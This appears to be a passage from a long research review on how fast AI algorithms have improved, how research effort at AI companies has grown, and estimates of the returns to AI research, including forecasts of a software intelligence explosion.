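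For the best models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to training compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the top scorer of the first period in their data, with GPT-4.5, which they estimate used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. But OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a stronger and much more expensive model than Llama 2, in March 2023. Starting from Llama 2 therefore exaggerates how fast compute grew at the frontier and how much it contributed to performance. If compute had grown about 4-fold a year, as it has for notable models generally, it would have risen about 10-fold between the two periods, not much more than the 7.5-fold shared gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues did find, using a different method, that compute had contributed more than algorithms since 2012, though their estimates of its share range from 60 to 95 per cent.

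Differences between developers can also distort estimates that rely on a statistical model. Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, the model will attribute some of the benefit to the wrong cause. Ho concedes that, by Whitfill's analysis of this problem, growth might be up to nine times slower than the 2024 study estimated.

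### Gains that grow with scale

If methods really became 22,000 times as efficient, researchers should be able to find the inventions responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them by experiment, but at small scale the team could account for less than a hundredth of the gain.

The researchers began with ablation experiments, which replace one component of a working system with an older version to see how much worse the system gets. They used a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. For each older component, they retuned the training settings and measured the extra compute needed to reach the same error.

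| Newer component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the network during training | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent word order | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05-fold |

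The savings also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the gain from adopting the transformer itself, gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the complete modern system was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older one. This is probably because an old part performs worse in a modern network than in the network designed around it. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate progress.

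Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for three other innovations from published studies. Networks that activate only some of their parts for each word reduce the computing power needed by about 2-fold, better datasets by up to 3-fold, and better ways of splitting text into units by about 1.6-fold. Combined with the earlier ones, these innovations account for a gain of about 76-fold, which still leaves a 290-fold gap.

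Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether some innovations save more compute in larger models. Before transformers appeared in 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, which process text one word at a time. The researchers trained both types at a range of sizes. After subtracting the error that no model can avoid, they found that the remaining error was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs.

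The small difference between those exponents compounds. When a transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's must grow by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to achieve the same reduction in error, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold. In the experiments, that advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high level of error to 29-fold at a lower one. Most other innovations did not become more advantageous as compute grew. A transformer with 2017-style components improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the newer components save a similar proportion of compute at every size.

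The second gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute differently between the size of the model and the amount of training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. The two recommendations require about the same compute for small models but different amounts for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to the DeepMind recommendation reduced the compute needed for typical training runs in 2023 by a factor of 3.7. This estimate assumes that developers had previously followed the Kaplan recommendation, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

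At 2023 scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold efficiency gain to the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold to rebalancing model size and training data, and 2.6-fold to everything else they included. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total gain and rebalancing for 16 per cent. The remaining 6.5-fold gap between this total and the older estimate could reflect better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

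That extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The largest LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 2023 training runs to which the results apply. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could be anything from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent innovations remained the main source of progress throughout this range, so that conclusion is more secure than the total.

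Scale dependence also makes the measured rate depend on which old method is used for comparison. If developers stopped inventing new methods and trained the same kind of transformer with more compute each year, their efficiency would appear to grow by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but would not grow at all compared with an earlier transformer of the same kind.

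This is a problem for the idea production function, which attributes growth in efficiency to research. Some of the measured growth would come from larger training runs, and it would stop if training compute stopped growing, even if research continued as before. Gundlach and colleagues found that a decade of algorithmic progress at a fixed small scale may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in the same period.

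### Better algorithms or better data?

Scale can't explain all of the improvement in AI models. Ho points out that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. The argument for data comes from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge thinks forecasters credit algorithms for gains that come largely from better training data.

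Millidge's main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). Their architecture and training setup are nearly identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's developers added vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Laboratories also pay heavily for such material. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, and believes that most of it comes from large AI laboratories.

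Millidge described all this as an impression from working in the field and proposed testing it by training old and new methods on both old and new data. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author ran a version of this test for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). They chose a representative public training method and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, the latest method and dataset improved on the earliest by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the two savings would give.

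The 3-to-1 ratio may not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit greatly from careful filtering. Large models can make use of text of mixed quality and may perform worse if filtering leaves too little text. Many improvements in method are also designed to keep large training runs from failing, and an experiment with small models doesn't measure that benefit.

Gundlach accepts that data matter but doubts that their quality explains most of the gain. OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-2 on the same modest dataset ten times or more, whereas people who reproduce it today usually train once on a larger dataset. Matching the smallest GPT-2 now takes about a tenth as much training text, but some of that saving comes from having more text and using it better. Gundlach suspects that quality itself contributed only a 2-fold to 4-fold gain, and finds Millidge's view more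 convincing for specialised tests such as advanced mathematics.

Algorithmic progress as defined here includes better data, so Millidge's argument doesn't change the total. It does affect which inputs researchers should count, because specialists who write training examples contribute to the gain but aren't counted as AI researchers. Developers may also have improved the data mainly for the skills that benchmarks test, in which case the measured gain would exceed the gain in general ability. Ho thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models apply some of what they learn to other work.

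### Which growth rate needs explaining?

The estimated return to research, r, depends heavily on which of these estimates is used. If research effort triples every year, as in the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, r is about 0.4 for a 1.6-fold yearly gain, 1 for 3-fold and 2.1 for 10-fold. These values fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in the simplest model of automated research.

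Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from this stage, but companies publish little about the compute they use for it. Ho's survey includes an estimate that the first reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, gained as much on some mathematics and science tests as they would have from about ten times the training compute, but a single gain doesn't establish a yearly rate.

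It is also uncertain whether progress has been steady. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence that the pace changed within the pre-2023 period they studied, but they had too little data to detect a moderate change. The newer estimates are higher, which could mean that progress has accelerated or only that they include more of post-training, and Ho is unsure which. For pretraining up to 2023, 3-fold a year is still a reasonable central figure, though part of it is probably due to growth in compute. For the best models since then, public data are not enough to tell whether the rate is closer to 3-fold or 10-fold a year.

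## How fast has the effort behind AI research grown?

Research effort at the leading AI companies about tripled each year up to 2025, and probably grew faster in 2026. Staff roughly doubled or tripled each year, and computing power for experiments grew slightly faster. The use of AI systems as researchers has grown much faster than either, but from almost nothing, and no company has published what share of its research budget goes to this.

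### Staff

Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates that total staff grew 2-fold to 3-fold a year, one for frontier laboratories in 2023–2025 and one for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022–2024. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives annual growth of 2.4-fold for Anthropic, 2-fold for OpenAI and only 1.4-fold for Google DeepMind.

OpenAI's staff has kept growing at roughly the same rate. The company grew from 375 to 770 people during 2023, according to The Information. By March 2026 it had about 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. The rise from 770 to 4,500 is about 2.1-fold a year.

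Many of these people don't do research, and the proportion who do has probably fallen. Epoch AI found that within about a year, sales and related roles grew from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open positions and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. Open positions are only a rough guide to staff, since one advertisement can lead to several hires or none. If a company's staff doubled while the share in sales and related roles rose from 17 to 31 per cent, the number in other jobs would grow only 1.7-fold.

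Head counts also leave out some people who contribute. Epoch AI aims to count only full-time, permanent employees, which excludes the part-time contractors who produce training data. For Google, it counts only the main AI division, so it may miss the kind of support staff it includes for OpenAI.

Counts of published papers give a much lower growth rate. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, found that AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40 per cent in 2017 to over 55 per cent in 2025. AI papers therefore grew only about 4 per cent a year faster than computer-science papers as a whole. If AI papers had doubled every year, as OpenAI's staff did, the whole field's output would have nearly doubled every year too. Nearly half of all computer-science papers since 1990 would then have appeared in 2025, which is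 implausible. Paper counts leave out work that companies keep secret, so they are a better measure of the public research that companies draw on than of the companies' own work.

### Computing power for experiments

Before the training run that produces a released model, a company tests ideas on smaller models, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The figure comes from press reports about documents for investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, and therefore counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024.

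Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs. Epoch AI estimated the cost of these runs separately, model by model. The largest was probably GPT-4.5's, for which it estimated ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price. Using values near the middle of those ranges, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour would have cost about $350 million.

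*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their computing costs when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost could be from $5 million to $51 million.

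These are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments because jobs fail and researchers stop to find errors. A company plans its final training run, by contrast, to keep every chip busy.

To turn these shares into a growth rate, researchers have to assume that experiments use a roughly constant share of all computing power. Cunningham and colleagues then use the world's stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most of the world's AI computing power is probably outside the frontier laboratories, so the laboratories' computing power may have grown at a different rate.

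Company spending has grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending has grown about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

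Spending growth could overstate or understate the growth in experiment compute. Spending includes the cost of serving customers, so if customers use a rising share of the chips, experiment compute has grown more slowly than the total. But each dollar also buys more computing every year. If the price of an operation kept falling at the rate Gundlach estimated for 2019 to 2024, about 1.6-fold a year, a company that tripled its spending in a year would get nearly five times as many operations.

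### AI systems as research staff

AI systems that write code and run experiments need computing power beyond what the experiments use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models that work on code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. It may still have been small afterwards, since a rise from 0.02 to 2 per cent would be 100-fold.

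OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, the company's AI agents ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

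Those two figures imply an average of at least $940 a day, or $235,000 over 250 working days. That is comparable to a professional salary, although OpenAI spends less to run the models than it charges for them. An hour of agent time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's time, so these amounts don't measure how much AI speeds up research.

The growth has been uneven. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing almost no spending by the median researcher in February, about $150 a day in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, spending would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long.

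### Combining the three inputs

Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth by its share of research spending. This assumes that a laboratory shifts money between inputs until an extra dollar yields as much research when spent on chips as on salaries. An input's share of the budget then equals the percentage rise in research effort from 1 per cent more of that input. If staff account for 30 per cent of the budget, for example, 1 per cent more staff costs 0.3 per cent of the budget. Spending 1 per cent more on every input would raise effort by 1 per cent, and a dollar yields the same on any input, so the extra staff must raise effort by 0.3 per cent. The calculation also assumes that doubling every input doubles effort, which is harmless because the exponent λ in the idea production function captures any losses when effort turns into progress.

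The result is less reliable if a laboratory can't buy as many chips as it wants at the going price. Another chip would then be worth more to the laboratory than it costs, so the spending share would understate how much computing power contributes.

Company accounts suggest realistic shares for compute and staff in research spending. According to Epoch AI, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, so compute made up 72 per cent of the two combined. Compute's share was 75 per cent at MiniMax and at least 59 per cent at Anthropic. These figures include staff outside research, so compute's share of research spending is somewhat higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models.

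A hypothetical laboratory spends 30 per cent of its research budget on staff, 65 per cent on experiment compute and 5 per cent on AI labour. In one year, its staff doubles, its experiment compute grows 3.3-fold and its AI labour grows 10-fold. The figures for AI labour are guesses.

| Input | Share of spending | Yearly growth | Natural logarithm of growth | Share × logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
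| Staff | 30% | 2-fold | 0.693 | 0.208 |
| Experiment compute | 65% | 3.3-fold | 1.194 | 0.776 |
| AI labour | 5% | 10-fold | 2.303 | 0.115 |
| Research effort | 100% | 3.0-fold | | 1.099 |

The last column adds up to 1.099, and e^1.099 is 3.0, so research effort triples. Experiment compute accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth. If staff tripled instead of doubling, effort would grow 3.4-fold. Without AI labour, and with a third of the budget going to staff and two thirds to compute, it would grow 2.8-fold. The estimate that effort grew about 3-fold is therefore fairly reliable for the years before coding agents, as long as the estimates of chip growth are right.

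For 2026, the result depends mostly on AI labour's share of spending, which is unpublished. If AI labour grew 100-fold but took only 5 per cent of spending, effort would grow 3.4-fold. If it took 20 per cent, with 25 per cent going to staff and 55 per cent to experiments, effort would grow 5.8-fold. Using one fixed share for the whole year is also inaccurate when the share is rising quickly. Calculating growth month by month, using each month's share, would be better, but outsiders don't have the data.

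Cunningham and colleagues suggest another method, subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. Bloom and colleagues similarly divided research budgets by wages. For AI, dividing by wages alone would understate the growth of effort, because most of the money goes to computing, which gets cheaper while wages rise. No suitable price index exists yet, and Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish one along with their spending.

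### Borrowed ideas, uneven skills and duplicated work

A company's own inputs leave out the ideas it gets from others. Universities and rival companies publish methods, and METR's review of the NanoGPT contest found that most of the gains came from published work. Companies can also learn directly from a rival's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train on. A company that borrows heavily may seem to get a lot of progress from little effort. If public research has grown more slowly than company staff, as the counts of papers suggest, figures for the companies alone overstate how fast the total effort behind their progress has grown.

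Differences in skill are also hard to see in a head count. Fast hiring may lower average ability, but the people moving into AI from other parts of computer science are not obviously weak researchers. Lu and colleagues found that mid-career researchers who had published more than about 82 per cent of their peers were the most likely to switch. But they are new to AI and may need time to repeat their earlier success.

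The totals also include duplicated work. AI agents could increase this duplication, since a researcher can easily set several of them to work on one problem.

### Crowding around the winning approach

Researchers can also waste effort when too many of them work on variations of the same approach, even if they don't repeat one another's experiments. Lu and colleagues looked for this in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers were spread over those words. The coefficient is 0 when the papers are spread evenly and approaches 1 when nearly all of them are concentrated on a few words. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, and then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Citations also became more concentrated.

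Lu and colleagues recorded 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, computer systems and theory over the same 36 years, and 53.81 per cent of those moves ended in AI. In a separate set of 73,089 peer reviews, reviewers' confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a 5-point scale between 2017 and 2025. This may be because many reviewers were newcomers or had to judge AI methods outside their expertise.

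To track the supply of ideas, Lu and colleagues treated each noun that appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years as an idea, and counted it as dead after three years below that level. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, and declined after each jump. The number of ideas in use levelled off and then fell, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. This number may be falling again since large language models arrived, but the data cover too few years to be sure. Lu and colleagues conclude that a breakthrough draws researchers away from the alternatives that the next breakthrough would need.

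The evidence that attention has narrowed is stronger than the evidence that this has slowed progress. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and a field may drop old terms because it has found something better. While attention narrowed, AI kept producing more new ideas than the rest of computer science, and algorithms kept improving several-fold a year. The study covers published papers, so it can't show whether the leading companies' private research has narrowed similarly.

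If crowding does waste effort, a constant λ accounts for the loss only if it is steady. If the loss has worsened since 2017, useful effort has grown more slowly than spending, and dividing progress by measured effort would wrongly attribute some of the effect of crowding to a shortage of ideas. More varied research could reverse that part of the decline in progress per unit of effort.

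## Does each gain in AI algorithms cost more research than the last?

Yes, each gain takes more research than the last, but the amount needed has risen more slowly, relative to progress, than in most industries economists have measured. Most estimates of the return to research, r, lie between 0.8 and 1.9 for AI and related software, compared with about 0.25 for the US economy. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research needed to keep the same pace if r is 1, and multiplies it by 16 if r is 0.25.

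The fall in research productivity is much more certain than any value of r. Suppose algorithmic progress sped up from 3-fold a year in 2022 to 10-fold a year in 2025, which is about the largest speed-up that public data allow. The pace of progress would have roughly doubled on a logarithmic scale. But research effort, tripling every year, would have grown 27-fold, so research productivity would still have fallen 13-fold. Even if the relevant effort had grown only 1.5-fold a year, research productivity would have fallen by more than a third.

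### Chess, the best-measured case

The most detailed data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024 and measured each update's effect in Elo points, a rating based on game results. Erdil and colleagues converted these points into computing power, using the project's data on how much stronger Stockfish becomes when it runs faster. They counted a gain of about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency, because doubling the computing power would have had the same effect. They measured research effort by the number of tests run each day on the project's testing platform, where developers check whether a proposed change improves play.

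This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily record of effort, enough to estimate both exponents of the idea production function. They chose the values that made the observed history most probable, allowing for random variation and for jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions. They estimated β at 0.48, so each doubling of efficiency cut the percentage gain from the same number of tests by 28 per cent. They estimated λ at 0.39, so doubling the number of tests raised the rate of progress by only 31 per cent. The resulting r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data do not rule out a value above 1.

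Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so dividing the two growth rates would have given an r of 2.4 rather than 0.83. This method works only if efficiency grows at a constant rate. In the model, the pace of progress changes at a rate of λ · g_E − β · g_A, where g_E and g_A are the growth rates of effort and efficiency. For Stockfish this is 0.39 × 0.23 − 0.48 × 0.55, or about −0.17, so progress was slowing by about 17 per cent a year. At an r of 0.83, the growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year in the long run.

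The estimate measures effort by the number of tests rather than people, so it provides little information about the value of an extra programmer. Developers may also run more tests when improvements seem within reach, in which case progress causes effort as well as the reverse. To separate the two effects, Erdil and colleagues needed a factor that changed the number of tests without affecting progress in any other way, but they couldn't find a suitable one. They did find a statistical link between testing and progress. If tests had no influence, a link this strong would appear only about 4 times in 1,000.

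### Four fields with one growth rate each

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. The growth in authors shown here follows from their figures.

| Field | Period | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in authors | r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
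| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 2.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 1.4-fold | 1.09-fold | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.12-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, and a more efficient algorithm here needs less experience to reach the same skill. SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best plan under given constraints. Linear programming improved far more slowly than computer vision, but its r is not much lower because its research community also grew slowly.

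All four central estimates are above 1, but only the SAT interval excludes 1, and the SAT estimate relies on a very rough efficiency figure. Erdil and colleagues derived that figure by combining the two-year doubling time of Moore's law with a study's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

One growth rate isn't enough to solve an equation with three unknowns, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of plausible values and using the data to narrow it. Their starting range for r was 0.03 to 37, and for computer vision a single growth rate narrowed it to between 0.8 and 2.4.

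Much of this precision comes from the starting ranges Erdil and colleagues chose, which assume that steady exponential growth in both efficiency and effort is the typical case. Under steady growth, r is one growth rate divided by the other, and their estimate for computer vision, 1.44, is almost the same as the 1.45 that simple division gives. For Stockfish, where better data allowed a check, division overstated r almost threefold. A single average rate can't show whether progress in computer vision was steady or, like Stockfish's, slowing down.

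The result also depends on how researchers measure efficiency. OpenAI's retraining experiments found a 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2019, which implies that efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every 9. If the number of authors grew as in the table, this slower pace would reduce r for computer vision from 1.4 to about 0.8.

### Adjusting the estimate for language models

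In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, starts from the computer-vision value of r, 1.4, and adjusts it upward for two reasons. One is post-training, which the computer-vision data leave out. Gains from different stages of training multiply, so their growth rates add. If post-training improved as fast as the basic training methods, efficiency would grow twice as fast for the same effort, and r would double. Forethought treats this doubling as the upper limit of the adjustment.

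The other adjustment is for new capabilities. A developer can use a more efficient method to train a better model at the same cost, and that model may be worth more than two copies of the old one. Forethought considers another factor of 2 plausible and settles on an r of roughly 1 to 4.

The post-training adjustment fits the definition of algorithmic progress used here, as long as research effort also includes the people who work on post-training. The capabilities adjustment changes what r measures, from savings in training compute to the amount of useful thinking that AI can supply. That matters for predicting what happens when AI does the research, but it isn't evidence that ideas have become easier for human researchers to find.

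Forethought then lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a future in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers could run more experiments each year as computing power grew. Each increase in scale may also have opened up new easy discoveries, since nobody had yet designed methods for models of that size.

These adjustments are based on judgement rather than measurement. Forethought did a rough check using algorithms outside AI. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer-science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of 4. Forethought advises treating this figure with great caution. Most programmers never try to invent a better algorithm, so their number is a poor measure of the effort behind the gains.

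### Counting one company's staff and chips

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for language models directly, using two measures of effort. The first was a count of papers, similar to Erdil and colleagues' count of authors. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with language models the highest.

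Ho and Whitfill's second estimate uses OpenAI's staff and computing budget after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold a year (1.1 in natural logarithms). Staff grew 2.3-fold a year (0.85) and compute 3.7-fold (1.3).

If staff are the only input, r is 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3. But this credits staff with any progress that additional compute made possible. Ho and Whitfill therefore gave compute a weight of 0.67, based on its share of research spending, and staff a weight of 0.33. Research effort then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year, and r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. In their forecasts of AI time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues treated experiment compute as the only input. With these growth rates, r would then be 1.1 / 1.3, or about 0.85.

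The weight given to compute has little effect on r. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute made up 59 per cent of the two combined. That share rises to about 75 per cent if the calculation excludes staff outside research, adds pay in company shares and uses a broader definition of research spending. Across that range, r changes only from 0.99 to 0.93.

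The growth of efficiency affects r much more. The 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues gave an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year, which alone puts r anywhere between 0.5 and 1.6. The growth of compute is also uncertain because Ho and Whitfill inferred it from spending. If the number of operations a dollar buys grew about 1.6-fold a year, as the fall in prices between 2019 and 2024 suggests, compute grew faster than they assumed, and r drops to about 0.75.

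Ideas borrowed from outside the company have the opposite effect. Language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, an idea that owes much to research in computer vision. Neither a count of language-model papers nor OpenAI's payroll includes that research. Ho and Whitfill expect that staff and computing power have grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would lower the growth of effort and raise r. For example, if the total effort behind OpenAI's progress only doubled each year, r would be about 1.6. But they also note that ideas from outside the leading companies may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models.

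### One ratio, two unknown exponents

When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data. Erdil and colleagues had this problem with the US economy, despite having 66 yearly observations. Research effort and productivity had risen together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that the data provided only as much information about the separate exponents as roughly three independent observations would have.

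The estimates could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research had no effect on growth. The estimate for r of about 0.25 depends on assuming that research does help, and it is somewhat below the 0.32 implied by the work of Bloom and colleagues. The case for a link between research and growth therefore has to rest partly on other evidence.

There is even less data for AI, and some of the results are odd. In the four fields with a single growth rate, the central estimates of λ range from 1.3 to 2.1. These values imply that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, with no net loss from duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the errors in λ and β largely cancel in the ratio of the two.

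The errors cancel only if progress is steady. Ho and Whitfill assumed that it was, though they acknowledged that it may have sped up with reasoning models. If the pace of progress had instead been rising by about 22 per cent a year (0.2 in logarithms), then in the formula that showed Stockfish slowing down, λ × 1.15 − β × 1.1 would equal 0.2. That gives an r of about 1.2 if λ is 1, and about 1.7 if λ is 0.4, as in chess, compared with 0.96 in both cases if progress is steady.

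Research budgets also respond to results. If investors pay for more staff and chips after a breakthrough, effort and progress will rise together even if the extra spending achieves little. Investors might instead increase spending to overcome a slowdown, which would make research look less effective than it is. Erdil and colleagues warn that estimates of research's effect could therefore be too high or too low, and no study has yet corrected for this in AI.

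### When more compute looks like better research

Growth in compute can inflate r because it lets researchers run more experiments, which a count of people or papers doesn't include. Giving compute a weight in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill do, at least partly corrects for this.

That correction doesn't account for the growing size of final training runs, which raises measured efficiency because some methods save proportionally more compute in larger models. At a small fixed scale, Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of about 20-fold in a decade, or only 0.3 a year in natural logarithms. Dividing this by the 1.15 growth in effort gives an r of 0.26, about the same as for the US economy. This estimate is closer to a lower limit than to a best estimate, because it combines different periods and leaves out post-training, but it shows how much of the apparent return could depend on growing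 compute.

Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. If that is the reason, slower growth in computing power would make research productivity fall faster, and an r estimated from past data would then be too high.

### How AI compares with other fields

The estimates are easier to compare if each is expressed as how much research a field needs to keep up the same pace of progress after doubling efficiency, or whatever else it is trying to improve.

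| Field and measure of effort | r | Research needed after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Corn yields, seed and crop-protection research | 0.2 | 23 times as much |
| US economy, research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | 16 times as much |
| Stockfish, tests run | 0.83 | 2.3 times as much |
| Company sales, research spending divided by wages | 0.9 | 2.1 times as much |
| Language models, OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 2.1 times as much |
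| Computer vision, authors of papers | 1.4 | 1.6 times as much |
| Chip density, research spending divided by wages | 5 | 1.15 times as much |

Returns to research diminish much more slowly in AI than in farming or the economy as a whole, at about the same rate as in typical listed companies, and faster than in chips. The estimate of r for AI would have to be several times too high for the true value to match the economy's. The calculation from small-scale experiments shows that an error that large is possible, but most of the other corrections are smaller, and some would raise r.

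The comparison is quite different per year. With research effort growing about 3-fold a year and steady progress, AI's research productivity falls by about two thirds annually, compared with about 7 per cent for chips and 10 per cent for research on corn seed. AI companies have kept up the pace of progress by increasing their research so quickly. Because the training efficiency of language models doubles in about eight months on the usual estimate, while corn yields take decades to double, even a modest increase in the research needed for each doubling adds up quickly.

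### Experiments that could settle the number

Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical work on the existing data will add little, and that experiments would be more informative. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each researcher improves an algorithm. Randomizing the budgets would keep the results from being skewed by promising projects attracting more compute. Such a trial could show how much compute contributes relative to skill. It would be less useful for estimating β, which requires comparing research at different levels of efficiency. The trial could add that comparison by having some teams start from an older training method and others from a newer one.

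Another proposed test is whether algorithms that succeed in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers can make progress with small experiments, and growth in compute has probably mattered less than the company figures suggest. If they don't, much of the past progress may have depended on increasingly large experiments.

Another proposal is to vary training data and algorithms separately to measure how much progress comes from each. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author have since run a version of this experiment on small models and found that newer data gave a larger saving than newer methods. If that also holds for large models, estimates of r should include the people who produce training data.

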